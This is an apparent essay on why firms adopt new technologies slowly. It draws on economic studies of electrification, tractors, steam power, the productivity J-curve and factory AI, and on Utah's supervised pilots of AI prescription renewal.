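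Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, so its use expanded as the switches improved and service areas grew. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that automatic switching in one town would save 100 a year in wages, while the equipment would cost 60 and reorganising the billing, repairs and records would cost another 50. The switching task alone would yield a profit of 40, but the company would lose 10 overall. In a town twice as large, the savings would be 200 and the equipment would cost 120. If reorganisation still cost 50, the company would gain 30.

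Once the conditions were right, AT&T mechanised the American telephone network quickly compared with the preceding decades. Feigenbaum and Gross report in *Answering the Call of Automation* that it mechanised over half of the network between 1920 and 1940. Even then, the work took two decades and was still incomplete, although a single company could make the decision on its own.

This case is a closer parallel to AI than the line shafts are. An AI model that drafts insurance decisions doesn't require a new building, but the claims department may have designed its forms, checks, complaints process and staff training around people making those decisions. Even if the model's drafts were excellent, the department would still have to change all of these.

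### When the workers lose from a better tool

Firms can be slow to adopt new technology even when the equipment is cheap and the organisation is simple. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. The researchers invented a cutting tool that wasted less of the firms' main raw material, and gave it to a random selection of them. Almost every firm stood to gain, and since the tool was free, the replacement rule predicts that they would use it at once, but few were using it after 15 months.

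J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, summarizes the experiment in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*. The summary reports that adoption had no systematic relationship with the ability of workers or managers, the size of the firm or the quality of its footballs.

Atkin and his co-authors suspected that the way firms paid their staff discouraged them from using the new tool. Cutters and printers usually earned a fixed amount per piece, so they gained nothing by saving material, and the tool slowed them down at first. A cutter who normally finishes 100 pieces a day but only 90 with the new tool loses a tenth of the day's pay, while the owner keeps the savings. The cutter therefore has a reason to tell the owner that the tool is no good, and the owner may have no better source of information.

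To test this, Atkin and colleagues ran a second experiment among the firms that had received the tool. In each firm they selected, they offered one cutter and one printer about a month's earnings if they could show the owner that they knew how to use the technology. They found that the offer significantly increased adoption, although the sum was small for the firm.

The payment compensated the workers, but the demonstration also let the owner see the tool in use, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. It is also unclear why the owners had not offered a similar payment themselves. Perhaps they did not know that the tool was worth it, or they were reluctant to change a pay system that everyone was used to. In either case, the obstacle was inside the firm, and a modest change removed part of it.

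AI creates similar conflicts. A lawyer who bills by the hour loses income by working faster, and an employee who shows that a model can do most of their job may reasonably worry about losing it. The experiment covers a single industry in one city, so the size of the effect may be quite different elsewhere. But it suggests that firms may be slow to use AI even when a subscription is cheap.

### The case for rational waiting

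Slow adoption may also happen without any obstacle. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) argues this using the farm tractor, one of the best-known examples of supposedly slow diffusion. American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about three million in 1960. Adjusted for inflation, a mid-sized tractor cost about the same in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, but farmers bought far more tractors in the later period. An earlier study of the Corn Belt concluded that in 1929, for every farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but had not.

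Manuelli and Seshadri object that this treats a 1920 tractor and a 1950 tractor as the same machine. Using prices and technical details for nearly all models sold between 1919 and 1955, they estimated that average quality more than doubled. The cost of farming with horses also changed, because it took a lot of labour and farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled in the 1940s. A farmer who kept using horses in 1933 could hire cheap labour, and the tractors available to him were mediocre.

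Progress itself can be a reason to wait, because it makes early buyers' machines lose value. Leaving out fuel and repairs, the cost of using a durable machine for one year is

cost of one year's use = price now − (1 − wear) × price next year / (1 + interest rate)

The faster a technology improves, the more it costs to use today's version. Suppose a tractor costs 1,000 and loses 10 per cent of its usefulness each year, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. If the price of an equivalent new tractor stays the same, a year's use costs about 143. If that price falls by 10 per cent a year, a year's use costs about 229, because cheaper new tractors reduce the old one's resale value. A farmer to whom a tractor is worth 200 a year should buy immediately in the first case. In the second, the yearly cost falls to 206 after one year and 185 after two, so the farmer should wait two years.

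Manuelli and Seshadri built a model to test whether farmers' profit calculations could explain the whole history of tractor adoption. Farmers in the model can rent every input and face no barriers. Each year they choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labour and land at that year's prices. The number of tractors in the model follows the real one closely from 1910 to 1960, including its S-shape. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model has about 30 per cent too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality held at its 1910 level, it has far too few in every decade, while the price of horses has little effect.

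The result is strong evidence that slow adoption doesn't prove that a barrier exists, but weaker evidence that there was none. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's parameters to match the number of tractors in 1910 and 1960, and estimated others from the ratio of tractors to horses in between, so some of the close fit is built in. They also smoothed the yearly prices with five-year averages, which they note partly makes up for the model's lack of adjustment costs. After 1940, the number of horses falls faster in the model than it did in reality. This error would arise if farmers kept horses they already owned, as the replacement rule predicts.

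*Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, by Gross, gives a related account based on what tractors could do. Early models suited only a few crops and field operations. They spread quickly for those uses, and reached other kinds of farming once manufacturers had developed a more general design. A count of tractors across all farms would show slow diffusion, even though farmers who had a suitable machine available were adopting it fast. The same could be true of AI in 2026 if programmers adopt it quickly because it works well for them, while nurses adopt it slowly because it doesn't yet work well for them.

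### What separates waiting from obstacles

Many facts about slow adoption fit both accounts. Adoption should speed up after a wage rise whether farmers had been waiting for it or had been stuck with old equipment that then became too expensive to run. The 1920s surge in manufacturing followed a wage rise, so its timing is little help in telling the two accounts apart.

Large gains among adopters do not prove that other firms were wrong to wait either. A cotton mill could have been right to delay electrification even if it would have raised the mill's TFP by 9 per cent. Damron's measure of TFP counts workers, spindles and horsepower, but leaves out the cost of conversion and the extra cotton that a more productive mill needs.

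Comparing new and established firms in the same market can help show why firms keep old equipment. If the new technology is not yet good enough, both should avoid it, but if past investment holds firms back, new firms should adopt it first. *Gaining Steam* (Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for the change from water to steam power, using 80,000 records of American flour and lumber mills from 1850 to 1880. Early in the period, about 29 per cent of new mills chose steam, while only 8 per cent of surviving water mills switched to it over a decade. Both rates rose by more than half as steam engines improved, so waiting for better engines explains some of the delay. But new mills remained about four times as likely to choose steam as established water mills were to switch to it. Size can't explain the gap, because steam suited larger mills and the established ones tended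 to be larger.

Hornbeck and colleagues fitted a model to these data and estimate that switching cost an established mill about two months' revenue. Some 90 per cent of that was money already spent on dams and other waterworks that the owner couldn't easily resell. This also suggests why the tractor model does so well without such costs, since a farmer could sell a horse to a neighbour.

The switch to steam remained slow even as the old mills closed. Only 2 per cent of the mills operating in 1880 had existed in 1850. Steam engines had high fixed costs, so many small new mills still opened with water power. Some later grew to a size at which steam would have been better, but by then they had invested in waterworks, which made switching less attractive. Hornbeck and his co-authors call this recurring lock-in. Each miller may have decided sensibly, but mills that adopted steam also made it more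 productive for others nearby, probably because local knowledge of the engines grew. Millers had no reason to count that benefit to others, so the industry as a whole changed too slowly.

Experiments can distinguish between the explanations more directly, by changing one suspected obstacle while the technology stays the same. The Pakistani firms had the same tool before and after the researchers offered the payment. If the firms had been waiting for a better tool, a month's wages for two employees should have made no difference.

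The obstacles can differ greatly between technologies. When Hornbeck and his co-authors reran their model with a new technology that had low fixed costs, it spread rapidly even though switching was as expensive as before, because small new firms started with it and never became tied to the old one. Renting an AI model is closer to that case than to buying a steam engine, which strengthens the argument that new AI-run companies could displace established ones. An established company's comparable sunk investment is in procedures, software and skills, and a low subscription price does not reduce it.

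## Why productivity gains show up late

A firm that rebuilds its procedures and retrains its staff may look less productive for a while, because the work takes up paid hours now and brings benefits later. If many firms do this at once, national productivity can look poor during a technological boom. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a puzzle now known as the Solow paradox. American labour productivity grew by 3.4 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.2 per cent a year from 1979 to 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

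Thirty years later, AI seemed to repeat the pattern. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports that investment in AI-related technologies had risen more than eightfold, to over $5 billion in 2016, while productivity growth from 2005 to 2017 was less than half its 1995–2004 rate. It describes four explanations considered by economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson.

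1. **False hopes.** The technology is less useful than its admirers think, so no large gain is coming.
2. **Mismeasurement.** The gains exist, but GDP misses them. A free map on a phone is valuable to its user and adds almost nothing to recorded output.
3. **Concentrated gains.** A few firms or workers benefit, partly at the expense of others. Software that helps one shop win customers from another raises that shop's profits but hardly changes total output.
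4. **Implementation lags.** The technology is as good as it looks, but firms need years to reorganise around it.

The three economists favoured implementation lags, partly because both the optimism and the weak productivity figures could then be correct. That makes the explanation convenient, but doesn't show that it is true. They had better evidence against the second explanation, since Syverson had earlier found that uncounted benefits from digital products were probably too small to account for the slowdown.

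### The productivity J-curve

Lags delay the gains. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that a new general-purpose technology also makes measured productivity too low at first and too high later. Their example is a company that wants to use machine learning and sell online. Some of its staff switch from making goods to writing ordering software, changing how the company hires and teaching customers to use the new system.

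Suppose the company has 100 employees who each make one unit of output a year, and ten of them spend a year on this work. Recorded output falls from 100 to 90 while the wage bill stays the same, so output per worker falls by 10 per cent. But the company has also created an asset, a better way of working that should bring in money for years. Statisticians count the wages and leave out most of the asset. When all 100 employees return to production, the new system raises output to 103. The extra three units are a return on the unrecorded asset, but in the statistics they look like a productivity gain made without new capital. A graph of measured productivity would therefore dip and then rise above its starting point, in a rough J shape.

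The same reasoning gives a formula for the error in TFP growth. With a single type of equipment, it is

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = m × s × (growth of investment − growth of capital stock)

Here s is measured investment in the new equipment as a share of output, and m is the value of unmeasured investment, including the cost of disruption, that goes with each dollar of measured investment. The formula assumes that the two kinds of investment grow together. Investment growth matters because statisticians miss some of firms' output, and capital stock growth matters because they also miss some of firms' inputs. If unmeasured output grows faster than unmeasured inputs, measured TFP growth is too low.

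Suppose an economy with output of about 1,000 a year has long spent 10 a year on computers. It owns computers worth 50, and a fifth of them wear out each year. Each dollar spent on computers requires two dollars of training and redesign, so m is 2. Computer investment then rises to 15 in the first year and 20 in the second, and stays at 20. True TFP growth is 1 per cent every year.

| Year | Computer investment | Growth of investment | Growth of computer stock | Measured TFP growth |
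|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 50% | 10% | −0.20% |
| 2 | 20 | 33% | 16% | 0.32% |
| 3 | 20 | 0% | 11% | 1.45% |
| 4 | 20 | 0% | 8% | 1.32% |
| 5 | 20 | 0% | 6% | 1.24% |

In the first year the error is 2 × 1.5 per cent × 40 per cent, or 1.2 percentage points, which is enough to make real progress look like a decline. Measured growth overshoots from the third year because spending on training and redesign has stopped growing, although firms still spend 40 a year on it. By the fifth year, the overshoot has made up only about half of the ground lost in the first two years.

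The hard part is estimating m, because company accounts leave out the hidden assets. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors use share prices. If investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, the difference may reflect skills and procedures that they expect to be profitable. An earlier study of computers found as much as $11.80 of market value for each dollar of computer equipment, though with a standard error of about $4. But investors may also pay extra for a company because it faces little competition or because they are too optimistic, and the method would wrongly count that extra value as hidden capital.

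Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) used this approach in *The Productivity J-Curve* to estimate that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figures once they included the hidden assets that go with computer hardware and software. The gap is large but built up slowly, averaging about a quarter of a percentage point a year since 1961, when their data begin. It also suggests that, three decades after Solow's remark, firms were still accumulating hidden assets faster than the official figures could reflect the benefits.

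### Computers and steam in the growth accounts

Computers did eventually appear in the productivity statistics, about eight years after Solow's remark. American business-sector labour productivity grew by about 3¼ per cent a year from 1995 through 2004, according to Byrne (2016), and then its growth slowed by more than 1¾ percentage points. If the faster growth had continued, business output in 2015 would have been 24 per cent higher.

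Growth accounting estimates how much of such a surge came from a particular technology by adding two contributions. The first is the growth of the technology's capital per worker, multiplied by the technology's share of national income. The second is the saving from producing the technology itself more cheaply. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) calculated these contributions for steam in Britain and compared them with estimates by the economists Oliner and Sichel for information and communications technology (ICT) in the United States.

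| Technology and period | Contribution to labour productivity growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Steam, Britain, 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain, 1800–30 | 0.02 |
| Steam, Britain, 1830–50 | 0.20 |
| Steam, Britain, 1850–70 | 0.38 |
| Steam, Britain, 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| ICT, United States, 1974–90 | 0.68 |
| ICT, United States, 1991–95 | 0.87 |
| ICT, United States, 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

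Between the last two periods, labour productivity growth outside farming rose by 0.89 percentage points, from 1.54 to 2.43 per cent a year. ICT's contribution rose by 0.92 points, so on this accounting it explains the whole acceleration. About 0.56 points came from giving workers more computers, software and telecom equipment, and 0.36 from faster progress in making them.

These figures do not fit the J-curve well. If firms had begun to profit from years of hidden investment in reorganisation, TFP should have accelerated in the industries that used computers. Instead, the contribution from TFP growth outside the ICT sector fell slightly, from 0.61 points to 0.47. The Cato Institute also cites an analysis that attributes most TFP growth since the 1970s to industries that produce information technology, which account for only 2.5 per cent of output. Firms may have been making new hidden investments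 during the internet boom, which would have held measured TFP down again, but in that case the 1990s surge is not a clean example of the later, rising part of the curve.

Steam power added very little to productivity for decades. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but by 1830 British steam engines supplied only as much power as water wheels and made up about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital. Even in 1870, almost half of all steam power was in mining and cotton textiles. Early engines burned too much coal to be profitable in most uses. Watt's design needed about 12.5 pounds of coal for work that a high-pressure engine in the mid-nineteenth century could do with five.

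Steam's effect on growth stayed modest even when engines were cheap and common. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one horsepower of steam fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. British firms used about 9.7 million horsepower by 1910, so the saving was worth about £38 million, or 1.8 per cent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that added only about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth. Railways accounted for 0.26 of the 0.38 points at steam's peak, and factory and mine engines alone never contributed more than 0.14.

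When Solow complained about computers, they were therefore adding nearly twice as much to yearly growth as steam did at its peak. American statisticians adjust computer prices heavily for quality, which Crafts estimates raises the ICT figure by almost 0.2 percentage points. Without that adjustment, the figure would be 0.48, still higher than steam's. He suggests that the real paradox may be that people expected so much of ICT.

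Crafts's results suggest a simpler reason for late gains than hidden assets. If a technology's capital earns 1 per cent of national income and grows by 30 per cent a year relative to the workforce, it adds only 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. The contribution becomes large only once the technology makes up a large part of the economy. Growth accounting leaves out some indirect benefits, such as the way steam let factories cluster in towns, and it can't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam. Crafts thinks these indirect benefits were negligible before 1850 and larger afterwards, so including them would make steam's effect bigger but no earlier.

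The two explanations make different predictions about individual firms. If small shares fully explain the delay, a firm can gain as soon as it adopts a technology, and only the national effect is slow. This fits the finding that American industries became more productive soon after they electrified. If the J-curve is right, adopters' own measured productivity should fall before it rises.

### AI in American factories

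McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, tested for such a dip in manufacturing. They worked with the US Census Bureau on a 2021 survey of plant managers, which covered AI use in six activities, including quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting, and technologies such as machine vision. They also used records of about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017. Only about 23 per cent of plants used any AI in 2021, and most of those used it lightly. The AI in the study was for prediction and control and predated ChatGPT.

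McElheran and her co-authors measured the early effect in three ways. Each estimate is the change in TFP associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use. The standard deviation measures how much AI use varies across plants.

The simplest method compared plants in 2021 that were similar in size, equipment, management and other software. Those with more AI had 1.33 per cent lower TFP. The second method compared each firm in 2017 with itself in 2012, assuming that almost no firm used AI in 2012, and gave a loss of about 2 per cent.

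The third method used differences in AI use that were unrelated to how much plants expected to gain. Plants whose managers did not list a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle used about 8 per cent more AI. If that expertise affects productivity only through AI, any difference in productivity between the two groups must come from AI. The resulting estimate is a 44 per cent loss of TFP. It also implies that the average plant loses about $11 million in profit, roughly all the profit it makes.

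The 44 per cent figure applies only to the roughly 3 per cent of plants whose heavier use of AI depended on having the expertise. These plants tended to have less digital data than average, which would make early AI projects harder. The method also divides a difference in productivity by a small difference in AI use, so if expertise affected productivity in any other way, the division would magnify the resulting error. But in single-plant firms and in workshops that make varied products to order, where expertise did not lead to more AI use, it had no significant relationship with productivity. This supports the direction of the result, although the losses of 1 to 2 per cent are a better guide to the typical adopter.

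McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, found that plants' earlier productivity did not predict their AI use. This is evidence against the explanation that weaker plants were simply more likely to try AI.

Older plants suffered most of the losses. Using the third method, McElheran and colleagues estimate that plants at least 25 years old lost 68 per cent of their TFP, and that about half of this loss came from abandoning management routines that had worked. For example, fewer ordinary employees reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. Comparing 2012 with 2017, however, they find a positive effect on productivity among the youngest firms. Firms that pursued growth through new products and markets also lost less, as did plants that make a few products in a continuous flow.

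Firms that used AI in 2017 and survived to 2021 grew faster in employment, sales and labour productivity than other survivors. AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.8 per cent employment growth over four years in which manufacturing employment fell by 1.5 per cent. Among younger plants, it was associated with about 2 per cent higher growth in labour productivity.

However, the later comparison includes only firms that survived. If AI projects ruined some firms, the survivors could look good even if the average adopter lost money. The data also don't record the year each firm adopted AI, so McElheran and her co-authors cannot say when the losses turn into gains.

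The dip found in the factories also differs in part from the one in the J-curve formula. In the formula, a firm that appears to lose output has made an asset of about the same value. In the factories, unfinished goods piled up, and old plants dropped practices that had helped them. Some of the lost output was probably an investment in learning, but the output lost by dropping useful practices was a real loss. Economists who added all the losses back into GDP as hidden investment would overstate productivity.

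The dip could be smaller for the AI of 2026 because firms can rent it without buying much equipment. But the biggest losses came where AI displaced an organisation's existing know-how, and an office that reorganises around AI agents could have similar losses.

### What would count against the J-curve

One objection to the J-curve is that it can explain any productivity figure. An optimist can attribute low productivity to firms still investing and high productivity to the results of that investment. Unless the theory specifies when productivity should start to rise, the optimist could claim every year that the gains are still coming.

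In the formula, a high level of hidden investment doesn't reduce measured growth by itself. If that investment grows at a steady rate, the hidden capital stock eventually grows at the same rate and the error in TFP growth disappears. A long slump in measured growth therefore requires either investment that keeps accelerating or a technology whose capital stock is still very new.

This makes AI a poor explanation for the slowdown that began around 2005. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, a 2022 talk on the same work, Syverson said the slowdown had lasted more than 15 years and affected 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In their 2018 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated how much hidden AI investment it would take to explain the American slowdown. GDP growth had fallen by 0.55 percentage points between 2000–07 and 2010–17, which was worth $107 billion in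 2017. Companies' measured investment in AI was $26 billion to $39 billion, so each measured dollar would have needed about 2.7 to 4.1 dollars of hidden investment beside it. They considered that plausible for 2017 but thought AI was unlikely to explain much of the shortfall in earlier years, when AI investment was far smaller. Whatever caused most of the slowdown may therefore still be holding productivity down, whether or not AI has a J-curve.

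It would count against the J-curve for AI if firms' spending on AI and the accompanying reorganisation levelled off for several years without any rise in TFP growth. The spending that matters here is by firms that use AI, not by those that build data centres. It would also count against the J-curve if companies with large AI investments permanently lost the extra market value that supposedly reflects their hidden assets, without becoming more productive. That would suggest the assets never existed. A single stock market crash would not be enough, since share prices fall for many reasons.

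The most direct test is to follow adopters and similar non-adopters for a fixed number of years, including firms that close. If adopters are still behind at the end, their early losses were not a successful investment. We can't tell from American productivity in 2026, because spending on AI is still rising fast, but plants that reported using AI in 2021 have already had five years to recover.

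## How rules, licences and opposition delay adoption

A firm that has bought a new technology and reorganised around it may still have to wait for permission to use it. Better management can't shorten that wait, and better technology might not either. Medicine has more rules of this kind than most industries, because governments control which products companies may sell, who may treat patients and who pays when treatment goes wrong.

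In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree with the state's professional regulators not to enforce certain rules against one company for a limited time. Under such agreements, Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI may use AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor has written. In October 2026 Nolla Health began using AI to issue first-time prescriptions for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Utah was the first state to allow this.

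### Legal obstacles

Some products need a regulator's approval before anyone can sell them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions, but by July 2026 it had not authorised any AI chatbot. According to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked for permission. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) quotes the law professor Sara Gerke, who asks whether Nolla's app is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot began. Like any state, Utah can waive only its own rules, so a company could build a business under a state agreement and then learn that it had needed federal approval.

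A licensing law can exclude a technology no matter how well it works. Normally only doctors, some nurse practitioners and physician assistants may prescribe drugs, so an AI system that chose the right acne cream every time would still need a licensed person to prescribe it. Utah made an exception by promising not to enforce parts of its medical, osteopathic and pharmacy laws against Nolla and certain clinicians who work with it. The promise covers only the service in the agreement, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), so a competitor with an equally good app has to negotiate its own agreement.

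Liability can slow adoption by making a service more expensive to offer. Utah's agreements leave patients free to sue, and companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside money to pay claims themselves, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Doctronic charges $4 for each renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. If one renewal in 100,000 led to a $500,000 claim, claims would average $5 per renewal, more than the entire fee. At one in a million, they would average 50 cents. An insurer with almost no claims history can't tell which rate is closer to the truth, so it will probably charge for the risk of the higher one.

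Other rules obstruct AI only because the people who wrote them assumed that a person would do the work. American drug law requires prescriptions to come from a licensed practitioner. According to MobiHealthNews' *Proposed legislation paves the way for AI to prescribe drugs*, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 and sent to a committee would let AI qualify as a practitioner if a state authorised it and the FDA approved it. For now, Nolla's prescriptions carry the name of a clinician who did not write them. Permits for driverless vehicles raise the same problem.

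Payment rules can rest on the same assumption. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, pays doctors for each visit according to their work, practice expenses and liability costs. Most of the cost of medical AI comes before its first use, and each further use costs very little. A fee based on a doctor's time would overpay the owner for each further use, while a fee based on the cost of that use would never cover the cost of development. Holland & Knight reports that federal officials proposed a separate payment category for this software in July 2026, starting with 21 billing codes for services such as reading eye scans.

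Differing local laws multiply this work. About 40 states have passed laws on how health providers may use AI in clinical care. If a company had to spend $500,000 on lawyers, clinical reviewers and negotiations in each state, entering all 40 would cost $20 million up front, and it might never recover the expense in the smallest ones. Doctronic, whose patients must verify that they are physically in Utah, has considered seeking a national route instead. But local laws also let some places start early, where a single national regulator might have refused everyone. Texas and Wyoming have waived rules for AI too.

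### Staged permission in the acne pilot

Nolla's patients pay about $5 a month, photograph their faces from five angles and fill in a medical history. The software scores the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels. It is not allowed to prescribe pills, and it must block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them afterwards. After the 500th patient, physicians check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology describes weekly checks in this last stage, whereas the state's published terms require monthly audits of at least 10 per cent of prescriptions. The state's terms also require two physicians rather than one in the first stage. To advance, the system must match the physicians'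 decisions at least 95 per cent of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a case that it must hand to a human. Otherwise, it stays at its current stage.

Once a system is good enough to pass, its progress depends on something else:

time in a stage = patients required / new patients per month + time regulators take to decide

With 25 new patients a month, Nolla would reach its 100th patient in four months and its 500th in 20, although the pilot is due to end after 12. With 100 a month, it would reach those totals in one month and five months. Advertising would therefore speed up the pilot more than a better model would. Nolla still had to start with the first 100 patients, despite its earlier results. It says that clinicians already agreed with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations, which is above the required rate, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe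 acne treatments* reports that the company had tested over 10,000 cases beforehand.

Regulators have a statistical reason to count patients. If a system makes a dangerous mistake in 3 per cent of cases, the chance that it makes none in 100 cases is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5 per cent. So 100 cases without a mistake are fairly good evidence that the rate is below 3 per cent, but not that it is below 1 per cent. Five hundred such cases are equally good evidence that the rate is below 0.6 per cent. A company needs about 30,000 to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, however good its model is.

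Agreement with doctors is also an awkward measure for a system that might outperform them. Legion, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines, must agree with doctors on more than 98 per cent of its first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. If the reviewing doctors misjudged 1.5 per cent of cases, a flawless system would agree with them 98.5 per cent of the time. It would pass the first stage but would not get past the second unless the regulators reviewed the disagreements and sided with the AI.

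Doctronic's pilot shows how long even the first stage can take. It started around the beginning of 2026, and in July human doctors were still reviewing every renewal, so it had saved them little time. Half a year is long enough for the time horizons of leading models to roughly triple at their recent pace.

Utah's pilot agreements last up to 12 months and can be extended at most twice, by a year each time, even if the pilot succeeds. The office can't change the underlying rule, so a company has about three years to prove itself and win a permanent change through the legislature or the regulator's own rule-making process.

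### Organised opposition

People who lose from a new technology often have more reason to organise than those who gain. Suppose an acne app saves a million patients $100 each a year and costs 10,000 dermatologists $8,000 each. The patients gain $100 million and the dermatologists lose $80 million, so the country is better off overall. But few patients will write to a legislator about $100, while the dermatologists already have a professional association and good reason to pay for a campaign.

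The economists Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott built a theory of economic development around barriers of this kind. In their model, from *Barriers to Technology Adoption and Development* (1994), a firm has to invest to improve its technology, and the price of each step depends on where the firm is. Roughly,

cost of a small improvement = barrier × (firm's technology / world knowledge)^a × size of the improvement

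where a is a positive number. The barrier stands for everything that makes adoption dearer in a particular country, including regulation, bribes, strikes and sabotage. A firm far behind the rest of the world can improve cheaply because others have already solved the problems.

A higher barrier in this model makes a country poorer without permanently slowing its growth. The country falls behind until catching up becomes cheap enough to offset the barrier, then grows as fast as everyone else. If a is 1 and firms invest a fixed share of their output, doubling the barrier halves the level of technology. That puts the country 35 years behind if world knowledge grows by 2 per cent a year, but seven years behind if it grows by 10 per cent. Faster progress at the frontier therefore shortens delays caused by higher costs. It doesn't shorten a fixed waiting period, such as a 12-month pilot, and it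 widens the gap between the technology people have during that period and the technology they are waiting for.

Parente and Prescott concluded that the barriers needed to explain the income gap between rich and poor countries were not implausibly large. They inferred those barriers from their model rather than measuring them, so the result shows only that the explanation is possible. In *Monopoly Rights* (1999) they modelled who creates the barriers. In each industry, a group of workers or other suppliers has the sole right to provide its services to firms that use the existing method, and it resists better methods that would make that right worthless. They estimated that abolishing such rights everywhere could roughly triple output with no extra inputs. That estimate is for an economy in which these groups control every industry, and no rich country is close to that.

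Utah's doctors openly opposed the Doctronic pilot. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement late, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot. The board accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its obligation to protect patients (Axios, *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*, 2026).

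The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the programme was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal. It also reminded the board that its role was advisory.

The board did not get its main demand, but the state made the conditions stricter. It removed two medicines from Doctronic's list and raised the requirement for leaving the first stage from 250 reviewed prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of medicines. If there were ten groups, Doctronic would need 2,500 reviewed prescriptions to clear them all. The licensing board set up a working group on AI that now comments on new proposals, and Nolla met the board before it got permission. A physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. The doctors had no legal veto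 and could not stop the pilot, but their advice slowed it.

It is hard to tell how much of the resistance came from self-interest, because doctors might object in the same way whether they were worried about their income or their patients' safety. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, told KSL that economic interests and worries about jobs were behind the resistance. Alan Smith, who heads the licensing board, pointed out that Doctronic's list of about 190 medicines included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

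AI companies are few and stand to gain a lot, whereas the people who benefit from a new technology are usually scattered and gain only a little each. The companies also have organised allies. The Cicero Institute, whose founder also co-founded the software company Palantir, wrote the template for many of the bills in Iowa, Idaho and other states that would license AI medical services. Doctors may therefore find it harder to delay AI than a technology that benefited only patients.

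### The case for going slowly

Delay can be worthwhile even if nobody's income is at stake. If a technology may do harm that nobody can measure yet, waiting lets people learn about the harm before they depend on the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors in which society learns about such risks over time. The best path in their model is gradual and usually convex, meaning adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. They also find that if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when technical progress is faster.

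A simplified two-year example shows how this can happen. Suppose a technology brings a sector a gain of 10 in the first year and, if it proves safe, another 10 in the second. It has a 10 per cent chance of proving harmful, and everyone finds out at the end of the first year. A sector that has already adopted it can't go back, and loses five times the second year's gain, or 50, if the technology is harmful. The expected loss from adopting immediately is 0.1 × 50, or 5, which is less than the first year's gain of 10, so the sector should go ahead.

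Now suppose the technology improves so quickly that the second year's gain is 40. The expected loss from being stuck with a harmful version rises to 0.1 × 200, or 20, while the benefit of starting a year early is still 10, so the sector should wait. If the technology turns out to be safe, the sector can adopt it in the second year and still get the 40.

In another sector, the harm might only equal the second year's gain. The expected loss would then be 4, so the sector should adopt immediately even if progress is fast. An economy with many such sectors would adopt gradually, starting where mistakes do the least damage. A one-year ban in every sector would protect the first sector but leave the second worse off by 6. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise find that when firms adopt inefficiently because they don't bear all the damage they cause, treating every sector the same helps but is generally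 not enough.

Similarly, Utah's office is less willing to permit a test when the possible harm is more severe or harder to undo. By that standard, an acne cream is a sensible place to start, since its most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The blood thinners on Doctronic's list are harder to justify, even though Doctronic can only renew prescriptions for them.

The case for waiting depends on how much regulators learn in the meantime, and they learn more from a supervised pilot than from a ban, which produces very little information. About three months after Doctronic's launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, objected that the state should have demanded data on renewals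 before it let the company start.

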